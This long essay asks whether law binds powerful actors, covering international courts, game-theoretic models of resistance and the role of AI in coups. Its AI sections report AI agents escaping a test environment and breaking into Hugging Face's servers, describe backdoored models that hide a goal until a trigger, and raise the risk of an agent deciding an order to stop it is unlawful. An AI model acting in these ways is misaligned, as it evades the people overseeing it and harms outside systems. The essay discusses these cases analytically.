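Some evidence from oil-rich states supports the idea that people have more influence when their government needs them. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes have tended to be less democratic, and one common explanation is that they have less need to bargain with their citizens. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, and governments still spend heavily on them because they vote. Being needed is one source of influence, but rights that people secured earlier can last a long time after they stop being needed. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such rights have never had to survive when almost nobody's work is needed.

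Both arguments are mainly about humans who use AI or institutions that stop needing humans, but a misaligned AI agent would have the same advantage. A corrupt manager has to recruit accomplices, any of whom might go to the police, while an agent that can run copies of itself needs accomplices only for what the copies cannot do.

### Building AI systems that refuse

Developers could also train AI systems to defect by refusing unlawful orders, and some legal scholars want the law to require this. AI systems would not have to refuse all such orders to match human soldiers, many of whom have obeyed them, including in Seoul. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation seizures of power have always needed. It tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks.

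Copies of a single model, unlike Granovetter's ten soldiers, would all tend to have the same threshold. If it is 0, all ten copies refuse at once, without waiting for another to refuse first. But wording that persuades one copy to obey will probably persuade the other nine.

Such refusals can protect people only if the system's instructions say what to do when a superior's order conflicts with the law. The imaginary robot buyers in Forethought's scenario left this open. The system also has to recognise that an order is unlawful. Yoon was the lawful commander of South Korea's forces, and his order was illegal because the emergency he described did not exist. An agent told to cut the power to a building might not know that a parliament is meeting there. A leader could also divide a coup into hundreds of small tasks that each look harmless.

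A simple rule might help with some of this, which is that an AI system declines any unusual and dangerous action unless it gets an explanation that somebody else can check. Similarly, the South Korean officer who delayed the helicopters only needed to know that nobody would explain the flight, and did not need to know about martial law.

Someone also has to verify that the training has worked. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until a particular signal appears, and such a model could pass ordinary tests. Forethought therefore recommends that auditors examine the training data and the code as well as the finished model. It also recommends security strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives from tampering with a model, because whoever can retrain a system can remove its tendency to refuse, whereas a general cannot quickly do the same to a reluctant colonel.

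It also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, which would make it harder for one company's hidden loyalties to spread through a whole army. But a government could then switch suppliers when one refused a request. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department turned to competitors, including OpenAI. The suppliers would need common rules on what their systems will refuse, or the most obedient one could win the contract.

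Refusal by AI also creates a danger. People need to be able to stop a misaligned agent, but an agent with a mistaken or self-serving view of the law might decide that the order to stop is unlawful. Developers can reduce this risk by training systems to decline a task and do nothing more. An AI that only refuses to help with a coup is much safer than one that sabotages anybody it suspects of planning one, but it is also a weaker check, because the leader can still look for help elsewhere.

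### Staff at the AI companies

For now, AI companies depend on human researchers, who usually learn about a dangerous model before anyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. That account comes from a letter by 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, who cited *The New York Times*.

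NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July asking for slower development of the most advanced systems. The number of signatures matters because, as in the threshold model, it is much easier to be the five-hundredth person to sign than the first. The article also reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

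At the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator examining the incident. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company said in an internal memo that it strongly agreed with the safety recommendations the three had made after leaving.

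The researchers gave a different account. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had heard that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets.

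Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had received access for recruiting work and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. They say she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. They also deny leaking information to the press about a new model that was harder to monitor.

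OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Constantin adds that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that disappearing messages were switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The researchers may have been hiding something, but many people use that setting for ordinary privacy. A company that builds dangerous technology needs to control who sees the details.

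The dismissals' effect on other employees depends less on who is right than on whether employees can tell what OpenAI permits. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal in September is a reason for dismissal in October, everyone left at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. A cautious employee who has to guess will wait for more colleagues to speak first. The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November.

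People at the companies also kept talking to reporters. In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest of these models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models entirely. Several said they feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The article doesn't give the number of employees who hold each view, and worried people are probably more likely to contact a reporter.

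The law gives such employees limited help. Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but that much of what worries AI researchers is still legal. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some AI employees who report a catastrophic risk, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group it covers.

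Mills also reports a debate about whether companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but customers and independent researchers could no longer find a model's faults by using it. The public would depend even more on the staff, and on whichever evaluators the company lets in, while AI takes over a growing share of the staff's work.

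## Great powers and international law

Grace compares AI to corporations, but the most powerful human organisations are governments. The United States and China each have far more money and people than any company, as well as armies and police. If the greatest danger from AI comes from the most capable systems, the fairest comparison is with the most capable organisations, and their record is much worse than that of corporations. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews. China's Great Leap Forward, a forced industrialisation campaign, caused a famine around 1960 that killed tens of millions of people.

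According to the argument Grace was testing, superhuman agents will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually take control of the future. Governments have come closer than companies to doing both. They have built nuclear arsenals and have several times come close to using them. Some have conquered much of a continent. No government has ruled everyone, and none has lasted forever, but new technology could conceivably change that.

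Companies may also look harmless partly because governments restrain them. No government would let an oil company own nuclear missiles. This does not refute Grace's argument, since humanity has also survived its governments, many of which answer to voters. But international law tries to bind states without a higher authority like the one states have over companies.

### Consent, enforcement and the veto

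The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court in The Hague, is the main court for disputes between states. It can hear a case only if both states have consented. They can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, or by both joining a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction over disputes about that treaty. A state can also accept the court's jurisdiction in advance over any legal dispute with another state that has done the same. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, count 74 states that have done so.

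According to Security Council Report's *The Rule of Law* (2016), the United States and the Soviet Union led the opposition to compulsory jurisdiction when governments designed the International Court of Justice in 1945. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), only the United Kingdom still accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance. China withdrew its acceptance in 1972, France in 1974 and the United States in 1986, while the Soviet Union never accepted it.

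Article 94 of the United Nations Charter obliges every member to comply with the decisions of the International Court of Justice in any case to which it is a party. If a state ignores a judgment, the other party can go to the Security Council, which may decide on measures to enforce it but has never done so. Any permanent member can veto such measures, even when the judgment is against that member. The Charter requires the parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, as Britain did in 1947 in a dispute with Albania, but this rule does not cover votes on enforcing a judgment.

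### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan waters. Nicaragua sued in April 1984. The International Court of Justice's summary of the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, recounts that the court ordered the United States in May to stop the mining and decided in November that it had jurisdiction. The United States then refused to take further part in the case. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and ordered it to stop and pay compensation.

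In October 1986 President Ronald Reagan signed a law giving the Contras more aid. Ten days later the United States vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the International Court of Justice's ruling in favor of Nicaragua. Its representative told the Council that nothing in the UN Charter could create consent to the court's jurisdiction where none existed. The following week, the UN General Assembly resolution *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986) called for full and immediate compliance, but the Assembly had no means of compelling it. The United States never paid compensation, and Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after its voters had elected a government friendlier to Washington.

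American politicians did more than the International Court of Justice to restrain US policy in Nicaragua. The Senate condemned the mining of Nicaragua's harbors by 84 votes to 12 before the court had issued any order, and Congress cut off military aid to the Contras for about two years. White House officials secretly kept funding the Contras, which led to the Iran-Contra scandal.

### The South China Sea award

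The Philippines brought its case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty whose members agree in advance to arbitrate many of their disputes. China had opted out of arbitration over sea boundaries. It argued that this excluded the case, and it refused to take part. The tribunal decided that the case was about what the convention lets a country claim rather than where a boundary should run.

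On 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China called the award null and void, and no international body had the power to enforce it. China has since expanded its naval, coast guard and militia presence, and its ships have used water cannon on Philippine vessels. China also punishes people for their part in Philippine policy (Collinson, 2026). In June 2026 it barred the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, and his immediate family from China, and forbade Chinese companies to deal with them.

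In Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail*, Lowell Bautista and Aries Arugay argue that the award mattered anyway, because China now defends much of its position in the convention's terms, and Vietnam and Malaysia have made claims consistent with the tribunal's reasoning. But The Irish Times (2026) notes that Vietnam and Malaysia have seldom used the award in their diplomacy. Fourteen governments signed the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (2026), which calls the award final and legally binding. Japan and the Philippines were the only Asian signatories. The United States also signed, though it has never ratified the convention.

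The award has probably helped the Philippines most by giving other countries a reason to support it. The United States held repeated joint maritime exercises with the Philippines in the first half of 2026 and gave the Philippine military four naval drones in June. A country with an equally good legal case but no powerful ally would have benefited less from such an award.

### The order to Russia

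Ukraine went to the ICJ two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Russia had not accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so Ukraine relied on the Genocide Convention, which both countries had joined. Russia had tried to justify the invasion by falsely accusing Ukraine of genocide in its eastern regions, and Ukraine argued that the convention gave Russia no right to act on a false accusation. On 16 March the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations immediately, but Russia refused.

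The Security Council could not act against Russia's invasion of Ukraine because Russia can veto its resolutions. *Legal Issues Surrounding Veto Use and Aggression* (2023) recounts that Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion. The General Assembly condemned it by 141 votes to 5, but the Assembly cannot impose binding sanctions.

Ukraine could bring the largest European war since 1945 before the International Court of Justice only through the Genocide Convention, which is not a treaty about the use of force. In February 2024 the court decided that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that the invasion itself broke the convention. That decision removed most of Ukraine's case, though the court could still rule on whether Ukraine had committed genocide.

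### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. It claims jurisdiction over crimes on its members' territory even if the suspect comes from a country that never joined, such as the United States, Russia or Israel. In March 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for President Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Putin stayed away from a summit that August in South Africa, which is a member of the court. Mongolia, also a member, did not arrest him when he visited a year later.

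The United States has retaliated against the staff of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In November 2024 the court issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and in February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions in response. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors. American companies may not do business with them, and many foreign banks won't take the risk, so a judge who lives in the Netherlands can lose the use of a credit card. The United States was trying to influence an institutional check by threatening the people who run it. The court had not withdrawn the warrant by the end of 2025.

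### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces struck military targets in and around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flew them to New York to face drug and weapons charges. Venezuelan officials said at least 80 people had died. The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, which the United States did not have. The American ambassador described the raid to the Council as "a law enforcement operation". Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maduro's Capture Was Not a Legal "Law Enforcement Operation"* (2026) argues that this label does not make the raid any more legal.

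Most international lawyers who commented thought the operation was illegal. Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* gives several reasons, any one of which would be enough. Drug trafficking has never counted as an armed attack. A state may not make arrests on another's territory without its consent. A serving head of state is also immune from arrest by other countries. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) also finds no plausible justification. It adds that the United States chose to work with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, instead of the opposition, which undermines any claim that it was restoring democracy.

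Kontorovich (2026), in *Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal?*, defends the operation while granting that most scholars disagree with him. The United States regarded the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, as the winner of Venezuela's 2024 election and the legitimate head of its government. González appeared to welcome the operation, and a government can consent to foreign forces on its territory. The usual objection is that only the government in effective control of a country can give that consent, and Maduro's government was in control. Kontorovich admits that his rule can be abused, as when Russia used a supposed request from an ousted Ukrainian president to justify its invasion of Crimea. But he thinks this risk is inevitable when no central authority can decide who governs a country.

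International law seems to have had little influence inside the American government. KEYT reports that a Justice Department memo reached no definitive conclusion about how international law applied to the operation, on the ground that it does not restrict the president as a matter of domestic law. Several members of the Security Council said the operation violated the UN Charter, but the United Kingdom and some others avoided saying so. A group of UN experts quoted by Common Dreams said this was the second time in four years that a permanent member of the Council had carried out an armed attack in flagrant violation of the Charter.

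American courts will generally try a defendant regardless of how he was brought before them. The trial of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's former president, and his wife will start on 1 June 2027, according to *Ex-Venezuelan dictator Nicolas Maduro and wife scheduled for June 2027 trial* (Deese, 2026). NPR's *Ex-Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro and wife seek to end drug charges case* (2026) reports that the couple asked the court in September to dismiss the charges on grounds of immunity. The judge, Alvin Hellerstein, died the following month at 92, so the case must go to another judge (Vasquez, 2026, *Judge Overseeing Nicolás Maduro's U.S. Case Passes Away*).

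### Why states usually comply

Wars and abductions are not representative of how states treat international law. The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all of the time. Governments follow rules every day that let airliners cross borders, embassies stay open and countries deliver each other's post, but this compliance rarely makes the news.

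One reason is reciprocity. A government that arrests foreign diplomats puts its own diplomats at risk. Such rules can hold without a court if both sides expect to deal with each other for a long time. Let *G* be what a state gains at once by breaking an agreement, *L* what it then loses in every later year, and *d* how much it values next year's results compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement pays if

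*G* < *L* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

Suppose a country could gain $100 million by breaking an agreement not to overfish shared waters. Its neighbour would then shut out its boats, costing it $20 million a year. If the country's discount factor, *d*, is 0.9, those future losses are worth $180 million today, so it should keep the agreement. A more impatient government, with a *d* of 0.8, would value them at only $80 million and break it. If the neighbour is too weak to shut out the boats, the country loses nothing (*L* is zero), and even a very patient government gains by breaking the agreement.

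States also care about their reputation, because a country known for breaking promises may find it harder to borrow money or make alliances. Other countries can retaliate as well. In 2003 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against American tariffs on steel, and the European Union threatened tariffs on more than $2 billion of American exports, including some from swing states in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs that December. But the United States later began to block the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

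States have complied with the ICJ's judgments more often than its famous failures suggest. Garay and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Constanze Schulte, who found that states had openly defied the court's final judgments in only four cases, including Nicaragua's. A less positive study by Colter Paulson, from the same year, found full compliance with 80 per cent of decisions up to 1987 and 60 per cent from then until 2004. States obey the court's temporary orders, such as the one to Russia, much less often. In 2023, Matei Alexianu put compliance at around 50 per cent, and falling as the court took on more controversial cases.

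Garay and colleagues propose bypassing the veto by letting every state enforce the court's decisions through countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful steps, such as suspending a treaty, that a state takes to make another state comply. The proposal would give the court many more potential enforcers, but they would have to act together to put much pressure on a great power.

### Whether treaties change conduct

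States choose which commitments to accept, so even perfect compliance would not prove that law constrains them. A treaty may screen states, attracting those that would have behaved well anyway, or it may constrain them, making them behave better than they would have without it. Political scientists have debated this question using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict ordinary payments abroad, such as an importer's payment to a foreign supplier.

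Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that countries that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 per cent less likely to restrict payments, after she allowed for other measurable differences. She argued that accepting it raises investors' expectations, so a government that later breaks its promise damages its reputation.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares such research to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The IMF usually urged countries to accept Article VIII only after they had removed most of their restrictions. In data on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. They were already behaving like signatories. Von Stein then tried to correct for motives that researchers cannot observe, such as a government's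 commitment to open markets, and concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that selection is a problem but argue that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. Marriage likewise attracts couples who already want to stay together and makes it harder to leave. They also object that von Stein's statistical method depends on strong assumptions. Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren later found that the effect of accepting Article VIII depends on whether a country's government has since shifted to the left or right, so a single answer for all countries is unlikely.

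The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is an extreme case of screening. It bans its members from possessing nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Full compliance would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether law can disarm a nuclear power.

### Low stakes and vital interests

States sometimes obey international courts even when doing so means a considerable loss. In 1994 the ICJ awarded the Aouzou Strip, a disputed desert territory, to Chad, and Libya withdrew its troops within four months while UN observers monitored the withdrawal. Nigeria at first rejected a 2002 judgment that gave the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, a much smaller country. Nigeria withdrew its troops in 2006, after the UN mediated an agreement that several Western governments promised to witness. Stronger states were watching both Libya and Nigeria, and neither country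 had a veto in the UN Security Council.

Great powers have mostly defied judgments about force and control close to home. Nicaragua, the Philippines and Ukraine are all weaker countries in a region that a great power wanted to dominate. Nicaragua probably did not threaten any vital American interest, meaning one on which the country's security depends. But a great power decides for itself which of its interests are vital, and no court can overrule it.

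Low stakes do not guarantee compliance either. In 2004 the ICJ ruled in the Avena case that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexicans on death row of their right to contact their consulate, and ordered it to review their cases. The reviews would have been a very small burden on the country, and President Bush wanted to comply, but state officials had to carry out the order. Texas refused, the US Supreme Court ruled that Bush could not force it to, and Texas executed some of the men without the review. Mexico wrote to the Security Council in 2014 but did not ask it to act, presumably because it expected a veto.

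### Nuclear deterrence

The strongest restraint on the great powers has been fear of one another's weapons. Since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, neither it nor its successor, Russia, has fought an open, large-scale war with the United States. Under mutual deterrence, each side keeps enough weapons safe from attack, for instance on submarines, to destroy the other even after being struck first. Neither side then gains from starting a nuclear war, so both have reason to refrain without a court ordering them to.

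Law has had a smaller role. Arms control treaties helped reduce the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and inspections let each side check what the other was doing. In 1994, the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether using nuclear weapons could ever be legal. The judges split seven to seven on the central question in 1996, and the president's casting vote decided the outcome. The court's opinion was that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

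Deterrence protects nuclear powers far better than other states. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. When Russia broke that promise, its arsenal helped deter NATO countries from sending troops to defend Ukraine. NATO's weapons probably also helped deter Russia from attacking Ukraine's supply lines in Poland.

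The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is only weak evidence that deterrence is safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for those 77 years would still have been about 46 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been about 93 per cent, only about twice as high.

Some of the close calls ended well because of one person's judgement. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He later said he had not been sure.

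## Whether law binds the powerful only under a balance of power

Fear of retaliation has restrained the great powers more than any court has, and Libya and Nigeria gave up territory to weaker neighbours while stronger states watched. This suggests that law binds a powerful actor only under a balance of power, where strength is distributed so that others can resist any single actor by acting together, even if none can match it alone.

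The thesis has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, an actor without a counterweight obeys no law it would rather break, so one clear counterexample would refute the claim. In the weak form, such an actor may obey, but its obedience is fragile because it can stop at any time and nobody can make it resume. Refuting the weak form would take several actors that kept to the law for a long time although nobody could have stopped them from breaking it.

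Both forms of the claim become true by definition if anything that makes an actor obey counts as a counterweight. A counterweight has to mean people outside the actor who can make breaking the law do the actor more harm than good, either by force or by withholding work, money or votes, so the actor's own conscience does not count. As with treaties, obedience is evidence that the law binds only if the actor wanted to do something else.

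Hobbes thought that law could never limit a sovereign, because "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) notes that Jean Bodin and John Austin, two other theorists of sovereignty, also found the idea of legal limits on a sovereign incoherent. This argument treats a government as one person who would have to punish himself. Real rulers depend on other people, and most of the recent theories start from that fact.

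### A ruler and two groups

The best-known of these theories is by the political scientist Barry Weingast, who argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) that limits on a government last only if its officials have an interest in respecting them. Officials have that interest if citizens will resist violations together, so the citizens' main problem is coordination.

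In his game, a ruler can respect the rights of two groups, A and B, or rob one or both of them. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. Resistance costs a group 1 whether or not it works, and it works only if both groups resist. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, give a version with full payoffs, listed here for the ruler, A and B in that order:

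| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs A, pays B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs B, pays A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the ruler robs a group, it loses 6 but he gains only 3, because the robbery destroys half of what he takes. If he robs only one group, he gives 1 of his 3 to the other.

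Suppose they play once and the ruler robs A. B gets 9 by standing aside and at most 8 by resisting, so B stands aside. A expects this and doesn't resist either, since resisting alone would leave it with 1 instead of 2. The ruler gets 8, more than the 6 he gets by robbing neither group. If he robs both groups, each should resist if it expects the other to, since it then gets 7 instead of 2, but not otherwise.

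The game therefore has three equilibria, outcomes in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In these, the ruler robs only A, only B, or both, and nobody resists. Respecting both groups produces the largest total payoff, 22, but is not an equilibrium.

It can become one if the players meet again and again. Suppose each group resists every robbery, including robberies of the other group, as long as the other group has always done the same. If either ever stands aside, cooperation ends and the ruler robs both from then on. When the ruler robs A, B now gains 2 by standing aside (9 instead of 7) but loses 6 in every later round (2 instead of 8). The condition for keeping a treaty applies here too, with *d* as the value of the next round relative to this one. B should resist if

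2 < 6 × *d* / (1 − *d*)

which is true whenever *d* is above one quarter. A ruler who expects both groups to resist does best by leaving them alone.

### What a constitution adds

The groups can do this only if they agree on what counts as robbery. Landowners might object to a tax that nobody voted for, while merchants care only about the seizure of ships. A ruler could then tax the landowners without worrying about the merchants. A constitution helps by publicly listing forbidden acts, so each group knows which acts the other will resist.

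Weingast applies the game to England's Glorious Revolution. Charles II had crushed his Whig opponents with the help of the Tories. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Bill of Rights that followed listed things a king could not do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises like this one. A crisis may help because it threatens both groups at once, so it is harder to buy one of them off.

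An election date can serve the same purpose as a written list. Citizens see different parts of what a government does, so they find it hard to agree on when to protest. Fearon (2011) points out in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that a known electoral calendar gives everyone the same signal if the ruler suspends an election.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends the idea from constitutions to law in general. It argues that law does not need a government with a police force. Ancient Athens had no specialised enforcement agency, and merchants in medieval Europe kept order among themselves. If a merchant cheated, the others could refuse to trade with him. But a boycott cost each of them business and achieved little unless most of them joined, so they needed a recognised person or body to declare who had cheated. The rules also had to be public, clear and stable,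 or the merchants couldn't predict whom the others would boycott.

On this view, courts mainly contribute information, which may explain why foreign aid projects that trained judges and equipped police have so often failed to create the rule of law. But Hadfield and Weingast's account still relies on a counterweight, made up of many ordinary people who must be able to hurt an offender when they act together.

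### Whether people resist in practice

Cason and Mui tested the game on more than 500 students in the United States and Australia, using neutral labels and real money. When students met new partners every round and could not communicate, the ruler robbed somebody in 92.5 per cent of rounds after the first 20. In another version, each group of three had a seven-in-eight chance of staying together for another round. Weingast's solution requires a chance of only one in four, but rulers still robbed somebody in 87.9 per cent of rounds.

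Repetition did so little partly because it also lets the ruler retaliate. If B resists on A's behalf, the ruler can make B the next victim. In one set of eight-round games, there were nine cases in which the ruler robbed one group in the first round, only the group he had paid resisted, and he went on robbing in most rounds. In eight of them, he turned on the group that had resisted. When the experimenters shuffled the labels so that he could not tell who had resisted, beneficiaries became significantly more willing to resist.

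Communication helped more. When the two groups could privately tell each other what they intended to do, the robbery rate in the long-running games fell from 87.9 to 53.2 per cent. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, repeated the experiment with a small team making each decision and found the same rates of robbery and resistance. The players were students playing for a few dollars, not citizens facing soldiers, but the results suggest that to balance a ruler's power, weaker parties need both enough combined strength and a way to talk that the ruler cannot watch.

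### When the ruler is stronger

Weingast's game assumes that joint resistance always succeeds. Suppose instead that the stronger side wins, and that each group has a strength of 3 and the ruler has 5. Neither group can beat him alone, but together they have 6, so a constitution that coordinates them can restrain him. If his strength rises to 7, the groups lose even if they coordinate perfectly, although neither the constitution nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

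The groups could keep up by growing stronger themselves. With a strength of 4 each, they could defeat a ruler of 7. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson likewise argue from history that liberty depends on the state and society gaining strength roughly in step. They think a state far stronger than its society becomes despotic, as Prussia's did, while a state that is too weak cannot enforce laws. The corridor is the narrow range between the two, where each side has to keep growing stronger to match the other. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place.

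The race between state and society continues only while it is close. A society that has fallen far behind has little reason to organise, because a bit more effort would still leave it too weak to win, and so it falls further behind. The theory is hard to test, however, because historians have few ways to measure a society's strength apart from its success in restraining the state, and strength inferred from that success can't be used to explain it.

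### Borrowed strength

A ruler's strength mostly belongs to other people. Suppose that 4 of the ruler's 7 are soldiers who could desert, and that only the other 3 are his own. If half of those soldiers go home, he has 5 left and the two groups can defeat him again:

| Ruler's strength | Left after half the soldiers desert | Two groups (3 + 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, none borrowed | 5 | 6 | Groups win |
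| 7, none borrowed | 7 | 6 | Ruler wins |
| 7, of which 4 borrowed | 5 | 6 | Groups win |

The second and third rulers look equally strong on parade. Only the third has to worry about what his soldiers think is legal.

Dragu and Polborn model this kind of dependence. A ruler chooses a policy, and officials or soldiers then choose how much effort to put into carrying it out. If the policy is illegal and the ruler later falls, they may be punished, and the punishment is worse the harder they worked on it, so they have a reason to put in less effort. The ruler may therefore do better with a legal policy carried out properly than with an illegal one carried out badly, even if he would have preferred the illegal one.

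Each soldier's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a soldier gains 10 by fully obeying an illegal order rather than stalling. If the ruler falls, the next government punishes half of those who obeyed, and each of them loses 100. When the other soldiers obey, the ruler has a 10 per cent chance of falling, so the soldier's expected loss from obeying is 5 and he obeys. When the others stall, the ruler's chance of falling rises to 40 per cent and the expected loss to 20, so he stalls too. Both patterns are stable. As in Granovetter's threshold model, people's expectations of each other can matter more than their preferences.

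Dragu and Polborn suggest that a well-known law can make soldiers more likely to refuse orders, much as the National Assembly's vote may have done in Seoul. But the law can do this only if punishment is a real possibility. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police within two years after its dictatorship fell in 1974, while Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than 20 years after their dictatorships fell.

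Ordinary citizens can add to the pressure. In Desierto and Koyama's model, from *The political power of civil society*, political insiders can weaken a ruler directly by joining the opposition, while ordinary citizens can only make governing so costly that insiders leave. The most effective organisations in the model have both as members. A church attended by generals and factory workers might be an example.

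All of these mechanisms stop working if the ruler does not depend on other people for any of their strength. A ruler with an entirely loyal automated army, as in Forethought's scenario, would be in the second row of the table.

### Obedience without fear

Other writers think this approach leaves out the main reason people obey. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked Austin's view that laws are orders backed by threats. A gunman who tells a bank clerk to hand over the money gives him a strong reason to obey but no duty to. People who take what Hart called the internal point of view accept a rule as a standard and criticise others and themselves for breaking it. Hart thought a legal system could survive if most citizens obeyed for other reasons, but its officials had to accept the basic rules that identify what counts as law.

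Hart also noticed that many legal limits carry no threat of punishment. Nobody goes to prison for signing a will without witnesses, but the will has no effect. Similarly, a president who issues a decree beyond his powers may commit no crime, but the decree is not law. A ruler's right to give orders comes from rules, so he would lose that right if he rejected all the rules.

This is a good answer to Hobbes's claim that legal limits on a ruler are incoherent, but it does not show that a ruler will respect them. For the limits to hold, other people have to treat an invalid decree as invalid, as Peru's army and police did with Castillo's.

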